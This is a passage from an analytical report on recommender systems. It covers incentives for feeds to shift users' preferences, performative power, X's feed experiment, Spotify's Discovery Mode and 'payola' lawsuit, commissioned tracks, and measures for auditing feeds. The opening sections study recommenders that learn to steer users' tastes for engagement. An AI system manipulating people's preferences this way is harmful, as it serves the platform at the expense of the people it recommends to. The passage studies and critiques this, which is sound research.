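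Using a random feed as the standard makes the verdict on a change in Joan's preferences depend on the size of the catalogue, which has nothing to do with whether the change is good for her. In the example of items A and B, with click probabilities as values, five rounds of A are worth 2.5 by her initial preferences and five of B are worth 1.5. If A and B are the only items, a random feed would soon have shown her B anyway, and five rounds of B are worth about 3.0 by the preferences she would have developed under that feed. Adding up the three measures gives 7.5 for A and 8.0 for B, so the penalised system still picks B. But if the app holds thousands of items, a random feed would hardly ever show her B. B's total then falls to about 6.5, and the system picks A.

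Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-term training would lead a recommender to act on its incentive to steer users, and they say that not all real settings have that property. All three studies are simulations from before 2025. They show that standard training methods can produce a recommender that steers users when there is an incentive to do so. Establishing whether a deployed recommender has learned to do this requires different evidence, and the experiments on live platforms described below mostly measure how much a platform can influence people.

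### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. Let $z(u)$ be some data about person $u$ under the current system, such as the minutes a week she spends on political videos, and let $z_f(u)$ be what it would be if the company made change $f$. The company's *performative power* is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z(u), z_f(u))\big],$$

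where $n$ is the number of people, $F$ is the set of changes the company could make, and $d$ is a chosen measure of distance. In words, one finds the average amount by which each possible change would move people, and takes the largest.

Suppose three people watch 30, 60 and 0 minutes of political video a week, and a new ranking would change this to 50, 40 and 10. Their viewing would change by 20, 20 and 10 minutes, an average of 16.7, so $P$ is at least 16.7. Average viewing would rise by only 3.3 minutes, but $P$ doesn't let increases and decreases cancel out. Because $P$ is the largest effect of any change the platform could make, testing a single change gives a lower bound, without access to the company's code or knowledge of its aims. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the measure can be used in advance to assess whether a platform could plausibly cause some change, and in retrospect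 to quantify what it did.

Hardt and colleagues use it to separate learning from steering. A company that trains a model on past data is learning what people are like. If it instead chooses a model by its results after release, for example through live tests, it can also gain by changing people, which is steering. They prove that steering can reduce the company's loss (its average prediction error, say) by at most $4LP$, where $L$ measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. The company therefore has little to gain from steering when $P$ is small.

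In a simplified model, people adapt to a company's classifier, much as video makers adapt to a ranking. The company has the most performative power, meaning the ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm, when it personalises its decisions. It has less when people have good alternatives, and it can have none when two companies offer perfect substitutes. This gives some theoretical support for middleware (third-party ranking services), though few feeds have a perfect substitute.

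The idea has been field-tested in web search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranges a person's search results in the background, imitating an update to the search engine's algorithm, and records how the clicks change. Because the arrangements are random, the extension can separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its relevance, which Google's ordinary click logs would mix together. The paper draws on tens of thousands of clicks. Its case study is the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google over its comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on the paper.

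Performative power over clicks measures a platform's effect on what people click on the page in front of them. Someone who clicks on whatever comes first may want the same things the next day. A platform with high performative power over clicks can steer people, but finding out whether any change in what they want lasts takes a longer experiment.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports an experiment on active American users of X, recruited through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76% of them used the ranked For You feed and 24% used the chronological one. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. In total,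 4,965 people completed the study.

The random assignment created two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, some switched to the ranked feed and the rest kept the chronological one. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, some switched to the chronological one and the rest kept the ranked one. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

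| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky unfavourably | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant at the 5% level, and no effect of switching off is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching off moved people by 0.017, and the reported P value of 0.453 implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone even half of the 0.12, the study should have detected it, so a small sample alone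 doesn't explain the lack of a reversal.

Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change in either experiment. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

A browser extension recorded what some participants saw in the ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and fewer from news outlets (11% against 27%). The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. People who switched the algorithm on also started following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Conservative accounts' share of posts in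 those chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who hadn't switched the algorithm on.

The researchers explain the asymmetry this way, and it may also explain why a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes from switching off the algorithm. By then, people had already chosen whom to follow, partly from the algorithm's suggestions. This also makes a chronological feed a problematic baseline, because the feed can still reflect the influence of the algorithm it is meant to be compared with.

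The evidence that the change lasts is indirect. A press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), reports that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. But the researchers never switched anyone to the ranked feed and then back again. They infer persistence from people who were already using the ranked feed before the study, and whose opinions and follow lists didn't change when they left it. The algorithm may never have influenced those people much. They had chosen their feed or accepted the default, and may differ from the others in ways that affect how they respond. The asymmetry remains when the researchers reweight the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality. Following the same people for another seven weeks after switching them back would have been a more direct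 test.

The experiment shows that X's feed changed people, but not that it promoted those posts in order to change them. In an expert comment published in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that such shifts may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, when the most engaging political content happens to be conservative. The feed data fit this explanation. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, and a system that ranks by engagement would favor such posts even if they never changed anyone's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The experiment can't show whether the shift came from those preferences, a side effect of ranking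 by engagement, or a strategy the system learned.

X could come closer to an answer by training one ranker to predict tomorrow's reactions and another to maximise reactions over the next three months, running each on a random sample of users, and comparing how far each group's interests move. A bigger shift under the longer horizon would suggest that the ranker had learned to shift interests because doing so increased reactions. Outsiders can randomise which feed people use, but not what the company trains the ranker to do.

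### Good recommendations change taste too

The friend who takes Joan to the opera might move her from 0.3 to 0.8, as item B does, and might choose an easy opera so that she will enjoy harder ones later. A recommender that learned to do the same would be exploiting user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Their test correctly identifies an incentive to change her, but it doesn't distinguish good teaching from manipulation.

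Krueger and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by distinguishing a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them the same. They usually prefer the first kind, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed, which is one reason they add the random feed as a second standard.

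*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models the problem more generally by letting the value of an event depend on which version of a person is judging it. It compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for, and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Joan's five rounds are a small example.

| Whose preferences count | Value of A | Value of B |
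|---|---|---|
| Joan's before she has seen B | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Joan's at the time of each round | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Joan's after she has seen B | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If the system may show her B only when all three standards favour it, she will never come to like opera. But requiring only that her later preferences favour B would allow the system to instil any taste it can.

No formula based on those six numbers can separate opera from quarrels, because the numbers are the same for both. The two cases differ in ways the clicks don't record, such as whether Joan asked for the change. If a listener tells an app that she wants to learn to enjoy opera, she has directed the change herself, and the app can plan several steps ahead on her behalf. For changes that nobody requested, Carroll and colleagues' more modest proposal seems the most workable. They would treat a large departure from the safe shifts as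 a reason to investigate, and accept that some of the flagged recommenders will be harmless.

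## Recommending the platform's own content and paid content

A company can misread Joan's clicks, or change her taste while trying to get more of them, without caring which items she ends up with. But if it owns, commissions or generates some of the items, pays less for them, or takes money for promoting them, it gains from steering her toward those items even when others would serve her better.

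### How a margin enters the ranking

Suppose a music service estimates the probability $\hat r(u,i)$ that listener $u$ will play song $i$ to the end. Let $m_i$ be the share of the song's usual royalty that the service keeps, which is 0 for an ordinary song and 0.3 for one whose label has accepted a 30% cut. The service ranks songs by

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \hat r(u,i) + \lambda m_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much predicted appeal it will give up for margin. For Joan, song A has an estimate of 0.60 and no margin, and song B has an estimate of 0.54 and a margin of 0.3.

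| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Joan hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | B |

B overtakes A once $\lambda$ passes 0.2. This is easy to detect with Grimmelmann's loyalty test, because the estimate of what Joan wants is separate from the score used to choose her songs. Joan would find it harder to notice, because at $\lambda = 0.3$ the bonus is only 0.09, which is enough to replace a song with one she likes a little less but not with one she would hate.

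Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, summarises two theoretical models of such steering. Bourreau and Gaudin place songs and listeners along a line, with each listener's ideal song at their own position. The platform steers listeners to songs with lower royalties even when other songs are closer to their ideal. In Aridor and Gonçalves's model, a platform that competes with its own sellers steers consumers towards its own products. This can leave consumers worse off by driving out the sellers.

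A service can acquire the same bias with no $\lambda in its code, through a live test like the one described earlier. Suppose one of the two rankers it compares happens to overrate songs like B. Managers value each completed play at 1.5 units, and the royalty is 1 unit for A and 0.7 for B. From 100 recommendations, A gets 60 completed plays and earns $60 \times 0.5 = 30$ units after royalties, while B gets 54 and earns $54 \times 0.8 = 43.2$. If the managers keep the ranker that earns more, it will recommend B to Joan.

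Old placements can have a similar effect. If staff put a cheap track at the top of a playlist for a year, it gets plays that any track would have gotten there. A model that doesn't correct for position will overestimate how much people like the track, and will keep recommending it after the staff stop promoting it. The model still passes the loyalty test, because it recommends the track based on that estimate.

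### Discovery Mode

Spotify lets artists and labels accept a lower royalty in return for a better chance of being recommended. They mark the songs that matter most to them, and Spotify adds that mark as a signal to its personalisation algorithms. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, the signal makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Artists and labels pay nothing in advance. Instead, Spotify takes a commission on the streams, which a distributor's *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ* puts at 30% of recording royalties. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, the signal and the commission apply only in Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix, so the same song earns its full royalty when a listener searches for it.

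In the terms used earlier, this is speaker-directed matching with a listener's veto. When a listener isn't engaging with a song, Spotify takes that into account later, including for songs in the programme. The veto works well against bad songs but poorly against second-best ones, because autoplay will play a tolerable song to the end unless Joan gets up to skip it, and the log doesn't record the song she would have heard instead.

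Spotify says that in their first month in the programme, artists see on average 50% more saves, 44% more additions to listeners' playlists and 37% more follows. It attributes these figures to "statistical modeling" that it doesn't describe. It also advises artists to switch the programme on when a song is going viral or a release is coming, when saves and follows would be rising anyway. The figures measure what artists gain and don't show whether listeners are better off. A listener who saves a promoted song evidently likes it, but might also have saved the song it displaced.

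An artist with no marketing budget could still find the programme worthwhile, but problems arise when every artist joins. For example, two equally appealing songs might share 1,000 streams, with a full royalty of 1 unit per stream and a signal strong enough to shift 300 streams.

| | Song 1 earns | Song 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enrols | 500 | 500 |
| Only song 1 enrols | 560 | 200 |
| Both enrol | 350 | 350 |

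Each artist does better by enrolling, whether or not the other does, so both enrol and end up with 30% less than they started with. Members of Congress raised the possibility of such a "race to the bottom" in royalties when the programme was a pilot, in a letter to Spotify's chief executive (House Judiciary Committee, 2021).

If every song carries the same bonus, songs are again ranked by predicted appeal, so Joan hears what she would have heard without the programme. She loses most when only some songs are enrolled. The race to the bottom is therefore mainly a problem for musicians, and evidence of it does little to show whether the recommender diverges from listeners' interests.

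### The legal challenge

In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she calls Discovery Mode a revival of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. She alleged that Spotify had sold its recommendations to her as based on her listening habits, then pushed mainstream artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber. Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense" (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*).

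No judge has considered whether the allegation is true. On 30 April 2026, Judge John Koeltl held in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that Capolongo had accepted Spotify's arbitration clause by continuing to use the service after notice of its terms. He sent her individual claims to a private arbitrator. He also dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so she can't bring them again, and stayed the case until the arbitration ends, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*.

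Capolongo objected that the arbitration filing fee was $215 and her damages only $5 to $21. Koeltl answered that his court charges $405, that an arbitrator can make the loser pay, and that she was really objecting to a Supreme Court decision allowing people to sign away class actions. The ruling may be legally correct, but it leaves one listener with little reason to pursue a small loss that millions may share. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that the ruling matters more than the allegation, because Spotify designed the system that now handles challenges to its conduct. An arbitrator can order Spotify to hand over documents, but outsiders may never see them.

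Two other routes remain: individual claims and state investigations. In June 2026 the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow began gathering individual claims from subscribers (*Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, 2026), and it has since closed the list to new clients. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced in April that he had demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about alleged payola. The law firm Benesch points out that authorities may not have to prove that a company meant to deceive or that any consumer relied on the company's statements.

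### Commissioned tracks

A separate controversy concerns who supplies the music on playlists people use as background. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, the journalist Liz Pelly (2025) traces it to 2017, when the owner of an independent label told her a rumour that Spotify was filling popular playlists with stock music. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* later compared streaming data with records from a copyright society. It found that about twenty songwriters were behind more than five hundred "artists", according to the copy of Pelly's report in Divert Records' *Spotify’s plot against musicians*.

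Spotify's internal name for the programme was "perfect fit content", or PFC. Exclaim!'s *Spotify Is Filling Playlists with Ghost Artists, New Report Claims* relays Pelly's account of the "Ambient Chill" playlist, which lost tracks by Brian Eno and Jon Hopkins and gained tracks from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish library of production music. By 2023 the team in charge was reportedly monitoring hundreds of playlists. Many of the production companies pay musicians a small flat fee and no substantial royalties, as TechRadar's *Spotify has been filling your recommendations with fake artists* explains, and the music is designed to cost Spotify as little as possible.

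When the rumour first spread, Spotify told *Billboard* that it had never created fake artists, that it owned no rights in the music and that it paid royalties on everything in its playlists. This is a good answer to a charge that it was promoting its own records, but it doesn't address the later charge that staff preferred other companies' tracks because they cost less.

The evidence about motive comes largely from former employees, one of whom told Pelly that resisting was "like trying to stop a train that was already leaving". The songwriters' records are stronger evidence, but only of who wrote the tracks. A songwriter who uses many names can still write music that suits a playlist well. Showing that listeners lost anything would require comparing how they felt about the new tracks with how they felt about the ones they replaced.

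### Music and video that the platform helps to generate

AI-generated content could cost a platform less than commissioned content, and the platform could make it with its own tools. But most of what companies have disclosed concerns material that other people upload. Spotify said in October 2026 that it had dropped more than 50 million tracks from recommendations that year as spam or low-quality AI output. It did so after finding that listeners skipped, ignored or rejected such tracks, according to Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026). Engagement data seems to have helped listeners in this case, although the claim that complaints then fell comes from Spotify itself.

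Since September, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" label on the profiles of invented performers. Spotify doesn't recommend their music unless a listener follows them, according to *Spotify перестав рекомендувати понад 50 млн неякісних ШІ-треків* (2026) from the Ukrainian trade outlet Mediasat. That default is strongly listener-directed, but Spotify offers no general switch for avoiding generated music. Its competitor Deezer has promised one by the end of the year.

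Spotify is also adding its own generative tools. Engadget reports that users can already remix and cover songs with AI, while Mediasat describes a remix tool still in development with Universal Music Group and the music company Believe. The AI Persona label depends on whether a real person is behind the profile, so an AI remix released under a real singer's name might not carry it. Spotify will therefore decide which generated tracks count as slop while providing tools to make other generated tracks. None of this shows that Spotify generates tracks itself and promotes them.

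Meta is a clearer case of a platform building a feed around its own generator. In September 2025 it introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos that people make with Meta's tools and can also post to Instagram and Facebook. People who open Vibes have presumably chosen to watch generated video, but Instagram would be favouring Meta's content if its recommender ranked Vibes clips above videos its users would rather see. Auditors would need placement data from Instagram to check this.

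### Testing for favouritism

Capolongo's experience can't show whether payment shaped her playlists. As Schnidman notes, Fleder and Hosanagar showed in 2009 that common recommendation methods push everyone towards the same popular items even without payment. A test has to distinguish whether the recommender favours promoted songs or songs that many people like.

An auditor can measure the effect of promotion directly by comparing promoted and unpromoted songs with the same predicted appeal. Suppose that, among songs with a predicted appeal of 0.6, promoted songs appear in 12% of the sessions in which they were eligible and unpromoted songs in 8%. If the two groups are otherwise alike, promotion explains the gap of 4 percentage points.

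This comparison understates favouritism if earlier promotion has already inflated the estimates. It misses favouritism entirely if the researcher matches songs on the final score, which includes the bonus. It overstates favouritism if labels enrol songs that are becoming popular for other reasons. A label could avoid this last error by tossing a coin each month to decide which of its songs to enrol. Because slots are limited, the gap between enrolled and unenrolled songs would still overstate how much each enrolled song gained. If enrolled songs rise from 10% to 12% by pushing the others down from 10% to 8%, the gap is 4 points but the gain is 2.

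Outsiders rarely have the company's estimates, so the *outcome test* uses how songs perform after placement instead. If curators rank songs only by how many streams they expect, songs at the same rank should do about equally well, whoever released them. If one group's songs consistently do worse than others at the same rank, curators have been placing them higher than their expected streams justify.

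Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) applied this idea to New Music Friday, a Spotify playlist of new releases. By Schnidman's account, higher-ranked songs generally did better after placement, which suggests that the curators were mostly pursuing streams. But songs by women and songs from independent labels ranked higher than their later performance justified. This is roughly the opposite of the favouritism towards major labels that Capolongo alleges, but it concerns an edited playlist rather than Discovery Mode.

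The outcome test is unreliable if it compares whole groups instead of songs at the same rank. Suppose a playlist admits every song expected to reach 50,000 streams. The major-label songs on it get 90,000 and 50,000, and the independent ones get 60,000 and 50,000. The averages are 70,000 and 55,000, so the playlist seems to favour independent songs even though it applied the same threshold to both groups.

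Placement can also distort the outcome being measured. If a service also promotes its favoured songs through Autoplay, the extra streams hide the favouritism. An unknown singer may get fewer total streams because nobody searches for her elsewhere, even if playlist listeners like her just as much. And a curator who tries newcomers to learn what listeners enjoy will accept weaker results for a time, as in the Fellini example, without being disloyal to anyone.

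The choice of outcome matters even more for commissioned background music. A commissioned piano track on a sleep playlist plays to the end because the listener is asleep, so it could get as many streams as a Brian Eno track even if every listener would have chosen Eno when awake. An audit would need to replace streams with a measure closer to informed preference, such as a blind comparison of the old playlist and the new one.

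Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), whose work Schnidman also reviews, work out the best combinations of consumer benefit and profit that a platform's rankings could achieve, and call the platform biased if it falls short of all of them. They found that Amazon and Expedia both did. This test allows for a company's need to earn money, but a platform could pass by putting nearly all the weight on profit, so passing doesn't prove that it is loyal to consumers.

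### What music recommendations are worth to listeners

Schnidman estimates how much listeners gain from Spotify's recommendations overall. He uses 160 million listening sessions from July to September 2018, before Spotify had sponsored recommendations. He models listeners, the recommender and the labels together. Labels decide what to release partly by what Spotify is likely to recommend.

| Replacement for Spotify's recommender | Listener welfare | Average song length |
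|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | about −2% | 8 seconds longer |
| Popularity alone | about −5% | 3 seconds shorter |

In 2018, the recommender was already more likely to suggest shorter songs, while people were more likely to listen to longer ones. Labels responded to the system by releasing shorter songs. Listeners in the model still did better with this system than with either alternative. They did worse with popular songs than with random ones, whereas in the Netflix simulation described earlier, popular titles retained more viewing than random ones. The studies measure different things, and Schnidman's model also lets labels change what they release.

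A 2% gain over random suggestions is modest for a system that organises so much listening. The data predate Discovery Mode, so they can't show how much it harms listeners. The model also infers welfare from what people chose to play, so it would count a song as wanted even if the listener was just too tired to skip it.

### Even treatment, disclosure and cheaper music

Grimmelmann proposes two rules for platforms with an interest in what they recommend. The first, from *Listeners’ Choices Online*, is that a law may require a company that selects content to rank its own by the same criteria as everyone else's. The company can choose any criteria, but it can't favor an item merely because it made the item, unless it lets users turn that preference off. His example is an app store that rejects other people's fart apps while promoting its own. The government can object without judging fart apps,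 because it is only protecting the choice of users who want them.

This rule works well against favouritism based on ownership, but poorly against favouritism based on price. The formula $\hat r + \lambda m_i$ applies to every song in the same way, and any label can raise its $m_i$ by accepting a lower royalty, so a service that owns no music could keep favouring tracks with low royalties without breaking the rule. A company could also choose a criterion that its own products happen to meet, so a regulator would have to ask why the criterion is there as well as whether it applies to everyone.

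His disclosure rule is broader. Platforms already have to label paid advertising in feeds and search results. Grimmelmann would also allow a law requiring them to disclose when a recommended item is their own, or when they have substantial financial ties to the speaker, since listeners can reasonably expect to know about an incentive to tell them one thing rather than another. Discovery Mode gives Spotify such an incentive. Spotify explains the programme openly on pages for musicians, but Joan can't learn from a general explanation which song in her mix carries the signal. She could see a label beside the title if she were looking at the screen, but for music that plays while she cooks, a setting that turns the signal off would help more.

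Favouring cheaper content can benefit subscribers. Suppose that replacing tracks on Joan's background playlist with commissioned ones saves the service 40 cents a month, and she would pay 25 cents a month to keep the original tracks. If the service passes on the whole saving, she is 15 cents better off, and she loses only if it passes on less than 25 cents. How much it passes on depends on how easily she could leave for a competitor. Aridor and Gonçalves also find that remedies for self-preferencing can reduce consumer welfare if regulators design them carelessly.

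A similar defence of Discovery Mode is that a little exploration can introduce listeners to artists they come to love. But the programme picks songs whose owners will accept less money, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be the songs most worth trying. The argument about price is stronger, but it assumes that Joan would agree to the exchange if she knew about it. A service could test that assumption by offering her a cheaper subscription whose background playlists use commissioned music.

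## Measuring the gap between the feed and informed preference

Researchers have several ways to measure the gap between what a feed shows Joan and what she would choose if informed. These methods can give different results for the same feed, so it helps to apply them all to one small example.

Five posts are available, and Joan's screen has room for two. The *informed value* of a post is what it would be worth to her if she knew its content and its effect on her. A value of zero means the post is no better than an empty slot. Suppose for now that an auditor knows these values exactly, instead of relying on proxies.

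| Post | Informed value | Engagement score | Company's estimate of her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | −1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The feed shows the two posts with the highest engagement scores, E and D. A chronological feed would show the two newest, B and C.

### Four measures of one feed

*Regret* is the value of the best pair minus the value of the pair on the screen. Writing $v(i)$ for the informed value of post $i$, $S$ for the posts the feed shows and $k$ for the number of slots,

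$$R = \max_{|T|=k}\sum_{i\in T} v(i) - \sum_{i\in S} v(i) = (5+4) - (1-1) = 9.$$

Adding the values assumes that one post doesn't change what another is worth. If A and B were about the same event, B would be worth less to someone who had just read A, and the regret would be less than 9.

The *baseline difference* compares the feed with some other actual feed, $S_0$, rather than with the best one:

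$$\Delta = \sum_{i\in S} v(i) - \sum_{i\in S_0} v(i) = 0 - 6 = -6.$$

Joan would do better by 6 with the chronological feed, but that feed still has a regret of 3.

*Rank correlation* compares two complete orderings. Joan's informed order is A, B, C, D, E, and the feed's is E, D, C, A, B. If $d_i$ is the difference between a post's places in the two orders, the squared differences are 9, 9, 0, 4 and 16, and Spearman's formula for $n$ posts gives

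$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 38}{5\times 24} = -0.9.$$

A correlation of 1 means identical orders and −1 means exactly opposite orders, so this feed nearly reverses Joan's preferences. But the formula counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, where Joan is looking. A feed in the order A, C, B, D, E has a correlation of 0.9 and a regret of 2, because it shows C instead of B. The order B, A, E, D, C has a correlation of only 0.5 but no regret. Rank-biased overlap, which the Maryland study of news feeds used, avoids much of this problem by giving the top places more weight.

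The *loyalty gap* turns Grimmelmann's loyalty test, which a feed can only pass or fail, into a quantity. With $\hat r(i)$ for the company's own estimate of how satisfied Joan would be, the size of the departure is

$$L = \max_{|T|=k}\sum_{i\in T} \hat r(i) - \sum_{i\in S} \hat r(i) = 1.7 - 0.6 = 1.1.$$

| Measure | Result | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 9 | How much better could the feed have been? | Informed values for every available post |
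| Baseline difference | −6 | Would Joan be better off with this other feed? | Informed values for the posts in both feeds |
| Rank correlation | −0.9 | Does the system order posts as Joan would? | Her order and the system's, for the same posts |
| Loyalty gap | 1.1 | Does the company act on its own best estimate? | The company's internal estimates |

The loyalty gap is in the units of the company's estimates, so comparing 1.1 with 9 is meaningless, but knowing whether each is large helps find the cause. High regret with no loyalty gap points to bad estimates, as when a company's only idea of what Joan wants is the engagement score. High regret with a wide loyalty gap, as in the example, means the company had a better estimate and didn't use it. A wide gap with low regret is also possible, if the estimates are bad and the company happens to ignore them. Performative power measures how far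 a platform can move people, and it can be high even when there is no regret.

### Amplification, and what to divide by

Public debate about feeds is mostly about whether they "amplify" something. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found the word in several proposed American and European laws, none of which defined it precisely, and asked, "amplified relative to what?" An *amplification ratio* divides the exposure that a set of posts gets in a feed by the exposure it would get under an alternative, so the ratio depends on which alternative is chosen.

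When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used those users as the denominator:

$$a = \left(\frac{\text{reach in the ranked group}}{\text{reach in the chronological group}} - 1\right)\times 100\%,$$

after adjusting for the sizes of the groups. Reach is the number of people who had at least half of a tweet on their screen for half a second. A ratio of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double.

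Outsiders have no such control group. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, therefore took the listener's side and divided by what the accounts she follows had published. For a subset $G$ of those accounts,

$$a(G) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{shown}}(G)}{N_{\text{published}}(G)\times a_F} - 1\right)\times 100\%,$$

where $a_F$ is the fraction of all the followed accounts' posts that reached her screen.

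If Joan follows everyone who wrote the five posts, and one author wrote both C and E, the two formulas give different results for that author. The ranked and chronological feeds each show one of the author's posts, so for a large group of listeners exactly like Joan, amplification by the Twitter researchers' formula is 0%. By the other formula, $a_F$ is 2/5 because the author published two of the five posts. The expected number on a two-post screen is therefore 0.8, and the ranked feed shows 1, which is +25%. If the denominator is instead the pair an informed Joan would pick, the ratio is infinite, because that pair contains none of the author's posts. None of the three results reflects that Joan got E, worth −1, in place of C, worth 2.

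The choice of denominator can make a recommender that ignores people's tastes look worst. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measures how often recommended items carry warnings, such as one for blood and gore, compared with the items in each user's history. Random or most-popular lists amplified the warnings most and personalised ones least. Much of this follows from the arithmetic. If 20% of a catalogue is gory but only 5% of what Joan watches is, a random list amplifies gore by 300%, while a personalised list with 4% reduces it by 20%. Joan's history is a reasonable standard if she chose it freely. But if an earlier recommender had steered her towards gore for a year, a list that recommended gore at the same rate as her history would show 0% amplification.

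The numerator also involves choices. Huszár and colleagues studied tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of those countries, the ranked timeline amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But when the researchers computed a ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party.

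The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences can overlap. If two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked feed, each politician's individual amplification is 100%. In the first party, the two politicians reach the same 100 people chronologically but different people in the ranked feed, so the party's combined reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. In the second, they reach different people chronologically but the same 200 in the ranked feed, so the party's combined reach stays at 200, an amplification of 0%. The group ratio is the right one for studying how many people hear from a party at all, and the individual ratio for studying whether the system favours a politician because of party.

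Even this experiment, which had a control group that outside researchers can't get, didn't isolate the effect of ranking. People with chronological timelines still saw posts that people with ranked ones had shared, which probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Twitter had also used the comparison to tune the ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing. The direction of the result has held up in later data, though. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues again found that right-leaning accounts got more exposure, this time in feeds from after Twitter's change of ownership.

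Amplification alone is not evidence that a feed diverges from its listener's interests. A listener may want her sister's posts to make up a larger share of her feed than of the day's posts.

### What readers of a news app said, saw and clicked

Auditors who lack informed values often use a company's logs instead, which hold several kinds of record that are easy to confuse. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app using its internal logs from January to June 2026. Park separates *preference* (the news categories and sources people selected in their profiles), *exposure* (the articles the recommender logged for each person each day) and *consumption* (the articles they opened), and also notes which part of the app each click came through. The logs cover 1,583 profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

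Of the 698 people with both a profile and usable clicks, 77% had selected the category they went on to click most. When Park shuffled the selections so that each person had somebody else's, the figure was still 62%, so agreement was only 15 percentage points above chance.

A stricter measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of categories two sets share by the number that appear in either. Someone who selects politics, sport and technology but mostly opens politics, business and crime has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The median in the audit was also 0.2, and the mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. So the profiles carry some information about what people will read, but not much.

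Some of the mismatch comes from having too few clicks. A person who has opened two articles has at most two clicked categories, so if she selected five interests, her overlap can't exceed 0.4 even if both articles match them. The median number of clicks was two in the third of users whose clicks departed most from their selections, and eight in the third whose clicks departed least. Among people with at least five clicks, mean overlap was higher, at 0.30.

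Park then checked whether the articles people clicked were among their recommendations. For 11,440 clicks, the log included a list of recommendations for the same person and day, and 11.3% of the clicked articles were on it. A list of the same length drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day would have contained 9.1% of them, a difference of 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.4). A list of the articles the app had recommended most to other people would have come within two points of the real one. About 65% of all clicks came through the headline sections, so improving the ranked list alone might not change much of what these people read.

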